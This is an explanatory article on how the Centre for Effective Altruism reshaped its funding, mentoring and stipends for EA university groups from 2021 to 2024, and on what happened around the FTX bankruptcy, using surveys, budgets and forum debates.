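# How the Centre for Effective Altruism changed its support for university groups after the FTX collapse

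## How did CEA support university groups before FTX collapsed?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good, and then act on them. Some give to global health charities, some work against factory farming, and others try to reduce risks to human survival such as pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and an online forum for the movement, and has a team that helps students who run EA groups at universities.

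FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of EA's largest donors, went bankrupt in November 2022. CEA's university work changed a great deal in the years around the collapse, but some of the changes came before it. In April 2022, CEA decided to stop funding full-time organisers on campuses, for reasons related to its own performance and other funders' plans.

An EA university group is a student club. Its main activity is the introductory fellowship, a reading and discussion course of several weeks in which newcomers learn the movement's main ideas. Groups also hold talks, give career advice and send members to conferences. The people who run them are called organisers and are usually students. Most groups are small. In the seven new groups that CEA coached in autumn 2021, 105 students finished a fellowship, about 15 per group (Rothman and Gledhill, 2022, *CEA Groups Q4 '21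 & Q1 '22 update*). Groups are also fragile, because organisers graduate. Stanford's group had several future EA professionals in 2015, went quiet in 2016 and then had only one active member for a few years.

CEA had several reasons for focusing on students. CEA wrote in its autumn 2022 strategy that students are still deciding how to spend their careers, and that they form close friendships at university, which make people more likely to act on an idea. Universities also supply a large share of EA's new members each year, so student groups shape what the movement becomes. Finally, many universities have already selected their students for talent.

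Some of the evidence came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA community building (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). It had surveyed 217 people whose careers it thought especially valuable for the long-term future. On average, they had first heard of EA or similar ideas at college age, and they listed local groups as a major influence more often than anything else. CEA reported that, by the survey's measure, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the impact of all EA groups. However, Bergal and Zabel, who ran Open Philanthropy's student funding, later reported that respondents gave EA groups 6–7% of the credit they gave to all EA-related sources for their career paths. Two thirds to three quarters of that went to student groups, or perhaps 4–5% of the total. That is still a lot for something so inexpensive, but the estimate relies on the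 memories of people whom a funder had picked out as successes.

### 2021: the plan for Campus Centres

CEA had been paying some organisers since at least 2018 through its Community Building Grants. In 2021 it narrowed the scheme and named 17 "focus universities", chosen mainly for their record of producing very influential graduates, such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists. All were in the United States or Britain except one in Hong Kong. Student groups elsewhere could still get money from CEA for books and events, but they had to apply for organisers' pay to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to help the movement grow.

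That autumn, CEA set out a much bigger plan. It would employ "Campus Specialists" for at least two years each to build a Campus Centre at a focus university, with an office, full-time staff and dozens of engaged students. CEA expected at least a dozen centres by 2024 and hoped that each would help eight or more people a year into careers on the world's most important problems. A specialist with no work experience would start at $66,900–$80,000 in the United States, or £42,200–£46,300 in Britain. CEA suggested that the founder of a centre could be managing a multi-million-dollar budget within three years.

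In the calculation behind this, CEA supposed that a good specialist would help create ten highly engaged people a year, each of whom would produce $2 million of extra value annually over a 40-year career. Using a discount rate of 20%, it put the present value of the ten at around $80 million. These inputs actually give about $100 million, but CEA may have allowed for the delay before people reach their best work. It acknowledged that the true figure was lower, since some of the ten would have found EA anyway. The result depends almost entirely on the $2 million, which CEA took from a rough estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the most impactful roles create millions of dollars of value a year.

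In the plan, CEA also apologised for the grants it was replacing. It admitted that it had never had a clear strategy for university groups, had offered grants for only a year at a time, and had left some organisers afraid of losing their income and careers if they fell short of standards that were unclear to them.

According to CEA's *Many groups metrics have grown by 100% to 400%*, 13 of the 17 focus universities had a funded organiser in the 2021–22 school year, up from six the year before. But the 24 grants that CEA had approved funded the equivalent of only 7.4 full-time posts for the autumn, some way short of a dozen staffed centres, and most of the new posts were part-time.

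### April 2022: CEA leaves the focus universities

CEA gave up the plan within months of launching it. In April 2022 the head of its groups team announced that CEA was ending the Campus Specialist programme and the paid internships attached to it. CEA directed organisers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy, which had launched two fellowships partly to take over this funding.

The main reason was that the team had spread itself across elite campuses, brand-new university groups, and city and national groups all at once. Demand for basic services at the focus universities had more than tripled in a year, and hiring took up much of the time the manager should have spent visiting campuses. Some of what the team built also didn't work very well. For instance, organisers had asked for more management, but weekly remote calls with a manager were less useful than CEA had hoped.

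In January 2022, full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford also rated CEA's services lower than those of other organisations and funders, at an average of 4.2 out of 7 compared with 5.1. In a second survey, organisers of less developed focus groups gave averages of 4.8 and 5.4. This is fairly weak evidence. The first survey split CEA's work into 13 items and everyone else's into eight, which CEA said may have lowered its average, and three universities can't have had many full-time organisers. Still, CEA scored lower than the others in both surveys, while new groups and city groups were reporting high satisfaction.

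CEA also worried that by seeming to "own" the field, it discouraged others from trying things. It thought Open Philanthropy was better placed to fund ambitious campus groups and let them run themselves.

CEA called the move a tactical shift in where money came from and said it was as excited about work at top universities as before. It returned to leading universities in 2024, on different terms. Money was not short at the time. Open Philanthropy was expanding, and Zabel wrote that summer of an "abundance of funding" for projects aimed at the long-term future.

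### August 2022: one main funder for organisers' pay

Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship paid for organisers' time and group expenses. It was broader than CEA's programme because it covered nearly any university in the world and was also open to groups on AI safety, forecasting or existential risk that had no EA label. The second scheme, the Century Fellowship, offered a few especially promising people early in their careers two years of support at $100,000 or more a year. Neither fellowship included mentoring or retreats, for which Bergal and Zabel expected to send organisers to CEA and others.

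They were selective, and by early August had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers they had evaluated directly. Bergal put truth-seeking and a firm grasp of EA ahead of ambition, because an energetic organiser who misunderstands EA can misrepresent it to more people. Zabel argued for generous pay. For example, she thought raising an organiser's wage from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if it made a very strong group, rather than a middling one, five percentage points more likely. She also warned that high pay might attract students who cared little for the goals and might look frivolous to outsiders.

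On 18 August the EA Infrastructure Fund stopped taking applications from university groups that were eligible for the new fellowship. The fund had been short of staff for months, and its managers agreed with Bergal that student organisers have an outsized effect on EA's culture. They concluded that a funder with time to think about strategy should make these grant decisions. They expected Open Philanthropy's bar to be somewhat higher, with about 68% of applicants accepted compared with just under 85% at their own fund, and thought the higher bar was probably right.

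They recognised that with Open Philanthropy making more of the decisions, its mistakes would affect the whole field. It was now the main funder that organisers of established EA groups could ask for pay, and it would stop taking requests from EA groups at the end of 2024.

### Autumn 2022: cheap help for new groups

CEA kept the part of its support that had gone well. Its University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP) gave organisers of new groups a mentor, training, ready-made materials and usually a stipend. The program had grown from seven pilot groups in autumn 2021 to 30 groups the following spring. CEA also kept Group Support Funding, which made small grants for expenses such as food, books and events, and had simplified the application so that groups got an answer within one to three days. By Rothman and Gledhill's count, CEA funded 75 small group projects in the first quarter of 2022,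 compared with 16 in the second quarter of 2021.

In autumn 2022, CEA's team adopted a strategy of concentrating on "scalable support", meaning help that could reach many students at low cost, and making it easy to start a group at universities that had none. Because its capacity was limited, it listed more support for the most established groups as something it would love to do later or see others do.

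Another argument for the choice, besides capacity, was that CEA's general advice was more useful to beginners. CEA thought it had a decent model of how to start a group but was much less sure what a good advanced group looked like. It tested how widely its advice could be used with a two-week starter programme, which 81 groups from over 20 countries joined. Organisers rated the programme well, but CEA missed deadlines, and some students felt that their mentoring calls were job interviews. CEA also decided that it had been too encouraging to a few people who needed to learn more about EA before founding anything.

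UGAP ran that autumn with 63 groups in 21 countries, and 104 of its roughly 112 organisers received a stipend. CEA estimated that the programme took 0.9 of a full-time post in staff time, including a retreat but not the time of outside mentors. Even counting the mentors and stipends, UGAP spent far less per campus than was planned for the Campus Centres, each of which was to have its own full-time team.

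For established groups CEA began to pilot a mentoring scheme, the Organiser Support Programme (OSP), into which it would fold UGAP in late 2023. The main offers to an EA student organiser in late 2022 therefore looked like this:

| Scheme | Run by | What it gave | Meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGAP | CEA | Mentor, training, usually a stipend | New groups, with some existing ones |
| OSP (pilot) | CEA | Mentoring, no stipend | Mainly established groups |
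| Group Support Funding | CEA | Group expenses, no pay for organisers' time | EA groups in general |
| University Organizer Fellowship | Open Philanthropy | Pay for organisers, group expenses | EA and related groups at nearly any university |

In the plans that accompanied the pilot, CEA said that UGAP would take only new and restarting groups from the next semester. It was also leaning towards a registration system, which it wanted in place by the end of March 2023. Under this system, CEA would assess new organisers and approve groups before they could apply for basic funding. The reasons it gave, which did not include FTX, were the growing number of groups and the need for organisers who could explain EA well.

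### November 2022: FTX fails

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, was EA's most famous example of "earning to give", the practice of making as much money as possible to donate it. He was the main funder of the FTX Foundation, which in February 2022 launched the Future Fund, a grant-making arm for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund's areas of interest included EA itself, and its team included William MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped to found CEA. The FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle distribute $1 billion. *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) noted that this would put the new fund on a level with Open Philanthropy.

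It lasted nine months. A report raised doubts about the reserves of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and on 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said his company would sell its $580 million holding of FTT, a token issued by FTX. ABC30 reported that other holders followed and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. On 8 November FTX in effect halted withdrawals and agreed to sell itself to Binance. Binance withdrew from the deal the next day, according to The Block's *FTX collapse timeline*.

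The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said in their statement that they had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business that had been funding them, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive. The company had received $6 billion in withdrawal requests over three days and had been valued at $32 billion at the start of the week, according to Morris (2022) in *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*.

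FTX collapsed because Bankman-Fried had been spending customers' deposits while assuring them that their money was safe. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. According to the sentencing judge, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

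When the news broke, the 63 groups in UGAP were in the middle of their autumn programme, and many had organisers who had never run a group before.

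## What did CEA tell organisers, and what happened to their groups?

CEA had little to tell anyone at first. A staff member wrote in *Community support given FTX situation* that CEA had no answers yet, and invited people who felt worried, angry or sad to talk to its community health team.

Reporters were soon writing to people in the movement. On 15 November 2022, four days after the bankruptcy, JackM (2022) posted *What to do if a reporter contacts you about FTX?* on the EA Forum, CEA's discussion site. Another user pointed to CEA's advice for group organisers, and JackM copied out the relevant part, which recommended that they "politely decline" interviews. CEA expected things to stay in flux for at least a few weeks and thought interviews would be harder than usual. It didn't yet have the capacity to offer advice or media training, though it might be able to later. In the meantime, it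 asked organisers to tell it about requests so that it could prioritise its help.

In *Media attention on EA (again)*, a CEA staff member gave the wider community similar advice, adding that public comments about FTX could have legal implications and that many negative articles were likely.

This was sensible advice for a student who knew nothing about FTX's accounts, but it dealt with journalists, and organisers also had to face their own members. Someone asked on the forum, in *FTX Crisis*, how the leaders of university and other groups should act and communicate, but the question received no comments.

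### Why leaders said so little

CEA's head of communications had been in the job for about two months when FTX failed. In *How CEA's communications team is thinking about EA communications at the moment*, Hashim (2023) recalled that his position was new, and that people in the movement had worried that nobody was clearly responsible for the work. He was also helping with the response of Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that legally housed CEA. In November 2022 he told the community to expect much less communication than it wanted. He said legal proceedings could last for years, and lawyers might scrutinise anything said by a person even loosely involved. Leaders also didn't know the facts yet and were extremely busy.

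A lawyer outside CEA set out the legal argument in more detail in *The relative silence on FTX/SBF* (2022; SBF is Bankman-Fried). The lawyer, a former partner at an international law firm who had worked on litigation over Enron and Lehman Brothers, explained why lawyers almost always tell people in this position to keep quiet. After a big bankruptcy, the parties to a lawsuit can use a procedure called discovery to demand documents and question witnesses, then compare what someone says now with what they wrote years ago. People often confuse what they knew at the time with what they later read in the press, so an honest statement can make it look as if they knew about a fraud and did nothing. A statement can also draw the people it mentions into the litigation. And because a bankrupt company's estate pays its lawyers out of the money left for creditors, pursuing false leads leaves less for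 the victims.

Organisations that had taken FTX's money also worried about clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate sues to recover some of the payments the company made before it failed. One commenter on the lawyer's post pointed out that a recipient's defence may depend on what it knew. In a case over Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, an appeals court held that it was enough for the trustee to show that later recipients had reason to investigate further.

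Very little of this applied to an ordinary student organiser. It applied to the senior people whom organisers would have wanted to hear from.

Many in the movement thought the silence was a mistake. Lawyers look after their clients, and what is safest for a charity or its trustees may not be best for EA. Some critics wanted CEA to work out in public what had gone wrong, and said that people who had relied on FTX funding needed information immediately. Another commenter on the lawyer's post thought lawyers could easily recommend silence for five to seven years. During that time, everyone who kept quiet would be under suspicion, and those with the most legal exposure might be unable to discuss reforms freely.

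The lawyer replied that the community could learn from the facts that came out in court and in the press, without asking anyone at legal risk to add to them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, gave a different reason for waiting. He argued in *My takes on the FTX situation will mostly be cold not hot* that discussion would be more thoughtful and honest once things had calmed down, which he guessed would take weeks or months.

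MacAskill's advisers first told him that things would be clearer by January 2023, but he did not record podcasts about FTX until March 2024. He had a blog post ready in March 2023, but by then Effective Ventures had commissioned an investigation from the law firm Mintz, which strongly opposed publication because his account might influence other witnesses. Zachary Robinson, who became CEA's chief executive in 2024, also wrote that he wanted to engage with questions about FTX but would wait before discussing his thoughts publicly. He had by then published an opinion piece in the *Washington Post* on what the movement had learned, but a commenter on CEA's notice of it, *Recent and upcoming media related to EA*, said that it rang hollow.

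In June 2023 CEA's interim managing director summarised several surveys about the damage in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West, 2023). A commenter wrote that leaders had gone quiet, citing legal reasons that did not seem very plausible, and that no major changes had followed. West conceded part of this, agreeing that some people had been slow to communicate with the public. He said this was part of why he had organised a fortnight of strategy posts on the forum.

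The legal argument is a good reason not to discuss what anyone had known about Bankman-Fried, but a weaker reason to say little about what would change. Opposing lawyers might, however, try to use even a new donor-vetting policy against an organisation.

### What students had heard about FTX

The surveys West summarised suggest that most students had not noticed any of this. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often surveys the EA movement, commissioned interviews with students on campuses between November 2022 and February 2023. Most had never come across EA. Of the 233 who had, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had first heard of it.

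This is decent evidence that FTX was not the first thing students associated with EA, but weaker evidence about whether FTX put them off. Someone who first heard of EA from a friend in 2021, and thought worse of it after the fraud, could answer both questions without mentioning FTX. As one commenter told West, it would have been better to ask students what concerns, if any, they had about EA. The interviews also ended well before Bankman-Fried's trial in autumn 2023.

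The results for the American public were similar. Rethink Priorities surveyed people before the collapse and again in February and March 2023. About 99% of those who knew of EA didn't mention FTX, and their opinion of EA stayed positive. But people who knew of both EA and FTX thought far less of EA, by about 1.5 standard deviations, though this estimate is highly uncertain. West gave no sample sizes for these surveys.

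In May 2023, CEA also asked some university organisers how worried they were about their group's image on campus. The average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect, although one thought that might change in the autumn. Organisers are well placed to notice hostility on campus, but the survey probably missed people who had already given up on their groups.

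West pointed out that even if only a few per cent of people raise FTX, most organisers will have met at least one of them. He guessed that EA's links with the technology industry, or with earning to give, caused more bad reactions than FTX did.

People already in the movement took the collapse much harder. Rethink Priorities surveyed them in December 2022 and got 1,312 responses, according to *FTX community response survey results*. Average satisfaction with the EA community had fallen by 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10. Of the 951 people who gave a rating for both before and after the collapse, 43% reported lower satisfaction after it and 4% reported higher. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with EA.

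These respondents weren't a random sample. Of the 3,567 people who completed the main EA survey, only 1,012 were willing to answer the questions on FTX; the other 300 respondents came from a separate survey. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to take part, but anyone who had left in disgust was unlikely to fill in an EA survey. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* reported that, in a later round, trust in CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours was still slightly below its December 2022 level, and 41% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that EA had a vacuum of leadership.

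If the FTX collapse hurt student groups in the first year, it may have done so more by discouraging the people who ran and promoted them than by putting off newcomers. None of these surveys tested this directly.

### What the movement's numbers showed

In October 2023 an anonymous forum user published *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, a compilation of public data on the whole movement. The user thought CEA had been too relaxed about the surveys and wanted to look at what people had done. Most of the measures began to fall at about the time FTX failed.

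| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter subscribers | Gained about 290 a month from June 2020 | Lost about 150 a month to September 2023 |
| Monthly donors to EA Funds | Grew year on year in every month | About 10% below 2022 in early 2023, and about 20% below by September |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | 2022 rate | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| CEA's online courses | Larger in 2022 than in 2021 | Generally smaller in 2023 than in 2022 |
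| Clearly negative phrases among top related Google searches | 1 of 19 in early 2022 | 8 of 19 in summer 2023 |

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. The online courses are the most similar of these to a student group's work, since the largest course is an introduction to EA. The author had no data on how many student groups existed or how many members they had, and thought that UGAP's figures from before and after the collapse could not be compared because CEA had narrowed the programme to new groups.

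The post left the causes open, but its author argued in the comments that FTX was the main one, because so many different measures had changed direction together around the time of the collapse. Falling cryptocurrency prices might explain fewer donations but not the change in EA Forum use, and Bitcoin had already lost about two thirds of its value in the year before the collapse.

Other commenters thought this went too far. A member of the outreach team at 80,000 Hours reported that several of its figures had dipped in the first half of 2023 but recovered by the third quarter. She thought lower interest because of FTX was probably an important factor in the dip. She added that her team had spent very little on marketing in the last quarter of 2022, and that growth in the second half of that year had been unusually fast and was likely to slow anyway. CEA's analysis of several EA projects suggested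 that the number of people discovering EA had grown by 73% in 2022 and was still growing by about 30% in 2023. West noted that CEA had historically aimed for 30% growth.

In his reply to *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, agreed that FTX had done more damage than most people in EA recognised. Daily figures showed new pledges dropping sharply in mid-November 2022. But the board of Effective Ventures had told his team to pause its end-of-year campaigns as part of the legal response, so FTX caused some of the drop indirectly rather than by changing people's opinion of EA. Freeman also found that committed supporters had become less willing to promote the pledge, which he considered a bigger problem than public awareness of FTX.

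I find the timing hard to explain without FTX, and the compilation is fairly strong evidence that the collapse slowed the movement as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much of that slowdown occurred in university groups.

### Reports from the groups

The most direct figures on students come from the Netherlands. In *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?* (February 2024), Leong asked organisers whether attendance or recruitment had declined. James Herbert replied that about 291 people had completed an introductory fellowship at a Dutch university group in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%.

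The timing fits, since nearly all of 2022 came before the collapse. But organisers had also told Herbert that there was far less interest in EA programmes and a lot of interest in AI safety ones. His totals left out students who took an AI safety course, so some of the missing 79 may have taken one instead. The totals also don't show how many groups offered a fellowship each year, so there may have been fewer organisers to teach it, or less money to pay them. Leong said university groups in Sydney had also had a hard time, and he put much of it down to students coming to campus less since the pandemic.

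The thread's clearest account of a damaged reputation was posted more than two years later, in May 2026, by someone in their first year of helping to run a group. Roughly 200 people visited the group's stall at a clubs fair, one of them to tell the organisers that EA lets rich people feel good while they get away with doing harm. Later, another student club agreed to hold a joint event and began advertising it, but withdrew after some of its members raised concerns about EA. The organiser suspected that FTX was behind both incidents, but the visitor didn't mention FTX, and the club didn't say what its members' concerns were.

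## Which payments and programmes were cut, and why?

CEA's financial losses from FTX's collapse are easier to trace than the damage to its groups' reputation. By September 2022, the FTX Future Fund had awarded $160 million in grants, and Fortune (2022) reported that CEA's share was $13.9 million. That was about twice what CEA had spent in 2021.

Under a later agreement, Effective Ventures' two charities paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to all the money they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The total covers every project Effective Ventures housed, including 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, so CEA's share is unclear. The British charity paid $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024), and the American one paid the rest.

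The repayment itself probably did little harm to student groups. According to Effective Ventures, all of the money came either from FTX or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported using their money for it.

Losing future grants mattered more. The British charity Effective Ventures said in its *Trustees’ Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* that it had raised money from other donors and scaled down planned spending in the affected projects. One of these, Project Solve, which aimed to get young people working on the world's most pressing problems, closed because FTX had been its only funder. CEA was in a much safer position because Open Philanthropy provided about 80% of its funding in 2023.

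### How far CEA's spending fell

CEA's spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to roughly $30 million in 2022, then fell to $25.1 million in 2023 and about $20.4 million in 2024. CEA published the 2021 and 2023 figures. The 2022 figure is calculated from a comment on West's November 2023 fundraising post, according to which spending in 2023 was $4.8–5.8 million lower than in 2022. The 2024 figure is calculated from CEA's later statement that its 2025 spending of $21.8 million was 7% higher than in 2024. Even after two years of cuts, CEA spent about three times as much in 2024 as in 2021.

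CEA described its 2023 cuts as an adjustment of its "pre-FTX plans" to the new funding environment. Many of the savings came from events. It kept the number of core staff level, partly because it had an interim leader and wanted to avoid decisions that a new chief executive couldn't easily reverse. In 2024 CEA gave a different reason, saying that its spending had grown much faster than its staff, which left too few people to improve its programmes. It therefore hired more people and cut other costs. Staff costs rose from 21% to 28% of the total, which implies that non-staff spending fell by about a quarter while staff spending rose slightly.

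The 2023 budget that West published allocated $1,260,191 to university groups, or 4% of the $31.4 million total, compared with $15.4 million for events. Closing the university team entirely would therefore have saved CEA little. CEA as a whole was running about 20% below budget, so the team may have spent less than its allocation.

In autumn 2024 a commenter who had seen figures only for Group Support Funding asked CEA how much the team spent in total. The commenter argued that the total would help small donors judge the team's cost-effectiveness and inform the debate about how much to favour elite universities. CEA replied that its largest costs were probably staff and Group Support Funding, followed by retreats, the internship and payments to mentors. It later said that it hadn't prioritised the question but still planned to answer it.

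Open Philanthropy's grants don't show whether CEA cut its support for university groups either. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended £584,685 (about $710,000) to the British charity and $276,127 to the American charity for CEA's Groups team. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF, 2024)* (2024) records a further £240,000 (about $323,000) in September 2024. That is about two thirds less than in 2023, but university groups may not have lost support, because the Groups team also supports city and national groups, and CEA could pay for student work out of its general grants from Open Philanthropy, one of which was worth $26 million in 2022.

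### 2023: a higher bar for organisers

In its review of summer 2023, CEA wrote that it had raised its bar for organisers "due to the decrease in funding in the space" and was turning away some people it would have supported in an ideal world. This is the most direct link CEA drew between the loss of funding and a decision about university groups, though it didn't name FTX.

CEA used criteria similar to those for Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship, but usually set a slightly lower bar because its support was cheaper and more introductory. It thought most of the applicants it rejected were not yet able or comfortable enough to discuss complicated EA ideas. It acknowledged that it had accepted some applicants it should have rejected and rejected some it should have accepted, and planned to check that winter whether its ratings of applicants had predicted how well they did as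 organisers.

The share of UGAP applications that led to participation fell from 61% in spring 2023 (33 of 54) to 51% in autumn (43 of 85). CEA may have become stricter, or the applications may have been weaker. Both rounds came after FTX failed, so they can't show how strict CEA had been before.

UGAP would have shrunk even without the FTX collapse, because CEA had decided in autumn 2022 to reserve it for new and restarting groups. About 20% of that autumn's participants were more experienced than the people the programme was meant for.

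### Late 2023: CEA stops guaranteeing stipends

CEA had doubts about stipends well before it dropped them. CEA's *Retrospective* on the autumn 2022 round reports that participants rated stipends among the three most valuable parts of UGAP, along with mentoring and the resource guide. But CEA wanted to know whether the organisers who valued the money were the ones it was most excited about. It thought stipends should perhaps be opt-in or based on need.

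CEA also asked organisers what their semester would have looked like without UGAP. Of the 20 who answered, ten said it would have been the same or very similar, and three said they wouldn't have been organisers at all. This is weak evidence about pay, since the sample is small and the question also covered mentoring and training.

By September 2023, CEA was considering need-based grants because UGAP participants could apply to Open Philanthropy for pay. It was also considering merging UGAP with OSP to simplify applications. In late 2023 it merged them, mainly to reduce overhead, and suspended guaranteed stipends for organisers of new groups. CEA said it believed the stipend money could have more impact elsewhere. It continued to pay for groups' expenses.

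Around the time of the merger, West said CEA might use extra donations to pay for an organiser in Boston, at a cost of about $110,000, help people travel to conferences, and support the EA Forum. He didn't mention student stipends, though he said these examples only illustrated CEA's bar for spending.

CEA didn't mention FTX in its reason for ending the stipends, but that reason matters more when money is short. A stipend that did some good was easier to justify in early 2022 than in late 2023, when the same money could have paid for conference travel that CEA couldn't otherwise afford. Still, given the doubts in the retrospective, CEA might well have cut back on stipends anyway.

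### How many organisers still got help

| Autumn | Programmes counted | Groups | Organisers | Organisers with a stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | UGAP only | 63 | 112 | 104 |
| 2023 | UGAP and OSP | 81 | 111 | 36 |
| 2024 | Merged OSP | 66 | 97 | None guaranteed |

In autumn 2022, 93% of organisers in UGAP received a stipend from CEA. A year later, 32% of organisers in the two programmes did, and in 2024 CEA guaranteed no stipends.

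The number of organisers with a mentor fell much less, though probably by more than the first and last rows of the table show, because the 2022 figures leave out anyone from an established group who was in the OSP pilot. 2023 and 2024 are better years to compare, and between them the number of organisers fell by 13% and the number of groups by 19%. The spring rounds changed even less, with 103 participants in 2023 and 98 people accepted in 2024. Small differences don't mean much, because CEA's counts vary. For example, it counted 42 organisers in UGAP's spring 2023 round in the retrospective, but 33 in the later review.

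CEA also guaranteed organisers less mentoring than before. In autumn 2022, UGAP participants met their mentor weekly for one to three months, then every two weeks for the rest of the semester. By 2024, the merged OSP was a three-week programme to help organisers prepare for the semester, although many kept their mentor until the semester ended.

CEA still accepted most applicants under the higher bar. In autumn 2024, it accepted 97 of 128 (76%), including people who were re-enrolling. They came from 25 countries.

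### Late 2024: CEA pauses the retreat and internship

CEA next paused two programmes it had usually run every year. One was a winter retreat for organisers, which 37 people had attended in January 2024. The other was a summer internship, which had shrunk from four interns in 2023 to two in 2024, despite more than 125 applications.

The team had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff, and CEA said it wanted to spend their time on other work, including running OSP, building up its grantmaking, and hiring someone to lead its work with a small set of leading universities. It considered both paused programmes relatively valuable, but thought they did less than some alternatives to help organisers run better groups.

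Cost may have played a part, since CEA had described retreats that autumn as among its more expensive and time-intensive activities. But CEA didn't give cost as a reason for the pause, and it was trying to hire at the time. It left open the possibility of bringing both programmes back, and was considering moving the retreat to the summer, when more groups could use it to prepare for the academic year. When a commenter from EA Netherlands asked how CEA had reached the decision, CEA replied privately.

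### December 2024: Open Philanthropy hands EA groups to CEA

For about a year after CEA stopped guaranteeing stipends, organisers could still apply to Open Philanthropy for pay. In late 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that EA groups could apply to its University Organizer Fellowship only until 31 December, and that CEA would take over supporting them. This reversed much of the change made in 2022, when CEA sent organisers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy.

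In CEA's announcement to organisers, the effects differed for each kind of funding:

| Type of funding | Before the handover | After 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Group expenses | Flexible grants from Open Philanthropy, or Group Support Funding from CEA | Group Support Funding, with set amounts for particular items |
| Part-time organisers' pay | Open Philanthropy | No scheme at either organisation, though CEA was considering one |
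| Full-time organisers' pay | Open Philanthropy until summer 2024, then CEA | CEA, which was funding two people and had no open application process |

Open Philanthropy said that funding student groups well takes a lot of attention. As its work grew, it wanted to pass some of its small-grant programmes to others, which also suited Good Ventures, its main funder. CEA knew much more about individual groups because it was already mentoring organisers and meeting them at retreats. Open Philanthropy stressed that it still valued EA university groups as much as before and that Good Ventures was not withdrawing from them.

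Ending part-time pay was a separate decision, which Open Philanthropy found difficult. It also stopped paying undergraduates to run groups on AI safety and other subjects, though it still covered those groups' expenses, so the cut was not a penalty for being associated with EA. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy clarified that it would still pay graduate students to run non-EA groups, such as those on AI safety, because paying graduate students was less unusual and their time was generally worth more. This exception did not cover graduate students running EA groups.

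### The argument over paying students

Open Philanthropy believed that stipends did some good, and had found the difference between what paid and unpaid organisers contributed "substantive, not enormous". Its main worry was how the payments looked. Few other student societies pay undergraduates to organise them. EA organisers already have to explain some unconventional ideas to newcomers, and Open Philanthropy didn't want them to have to defend their own pay as well. Its rates, generally equivalent to $21–27 an hour for American undergraduates, made their pay harder to defend.

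Some people objected that dropping stipends to look frugal made little sense for a movement built on cost-effectiveness. If paying organisers is a good use of money, they argued, then achieving the same good without stipends would mean spending more elsewhere. Organisers would also be in the awkward position of telling newcomers that EA's principles favour the stipends, but that funders had dropped them because newcomers might not understand.

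The reply was that an organiser's job is largely to persuade other students to be more altruistic. If being paid makes organisers less persuasive, the stipend is less cost-effective, and a funder that takes this into account isn't compromising its principles. I think this is right, but how much it matters depends on how much pay puts students off, and neither side had direct evidence about that.

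The stronger objection concerned students who need to earn money. One organiser commented on CEA's announcement that she had expected to need a job to cover her living costs, which she couldn't have combined with studying and running a group. A part-time grant from Open Philanthropy solved the problem. She was her group's only organiser, and she feared that without such grants some groups would never start, others would close, and only well-off students would be able to run them.

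Another commenter guessed that few applicants were in real financial difficulty and that most just wanted an incentive to organise for 8–20 hours a week. A third thought that hardship was the wrong test, because having a job is normal for students. This commenter cited a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week, and a figure of 43% for full-time US students. The same commenter estimated that unpaid committee work for other student societies usually takes two to five hours a week and rarely falls on one person.

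Unpaid organising may also affect who gets jobs later. Running a group is a common way to gain experience for competitive jobs at EA organisations. If only students with family money can afford to do it, employers will miss some of the best candidates. One critic of the change suggested paying only students with financial need, at no more than their university's usual wage for student jobs. In the United States, funders could use existing financial aid assessments to decide who qualified.

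This seems to me a better policy than ending part-time pay altogether. A student on an ordinary campus wage has much less to explain to newcomers than one on $27 an hour, and the money would go to people who couldn't otherwise organise. But it would be difficult to administer, particularly outside the United States. CEA had raised the idea of need-based stipends twice in 2023, and the second time said it had to look further into whether they were practical.

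CEA accepted much of the objection. Joris Pijpers, who led its university team, replied that some organisers probably could run a group only with a stipend, and that the important question was how many. He said the team was keeping the concern about diversity in mind and would consult current, former and potential organisers in the new year. CEA saw some value in financial support, especially combined with other help, but it recognised Open Philanthropy's concerns and lacked the staff to set up a scheme straight away. It expected to publish more, "ideally by summer".

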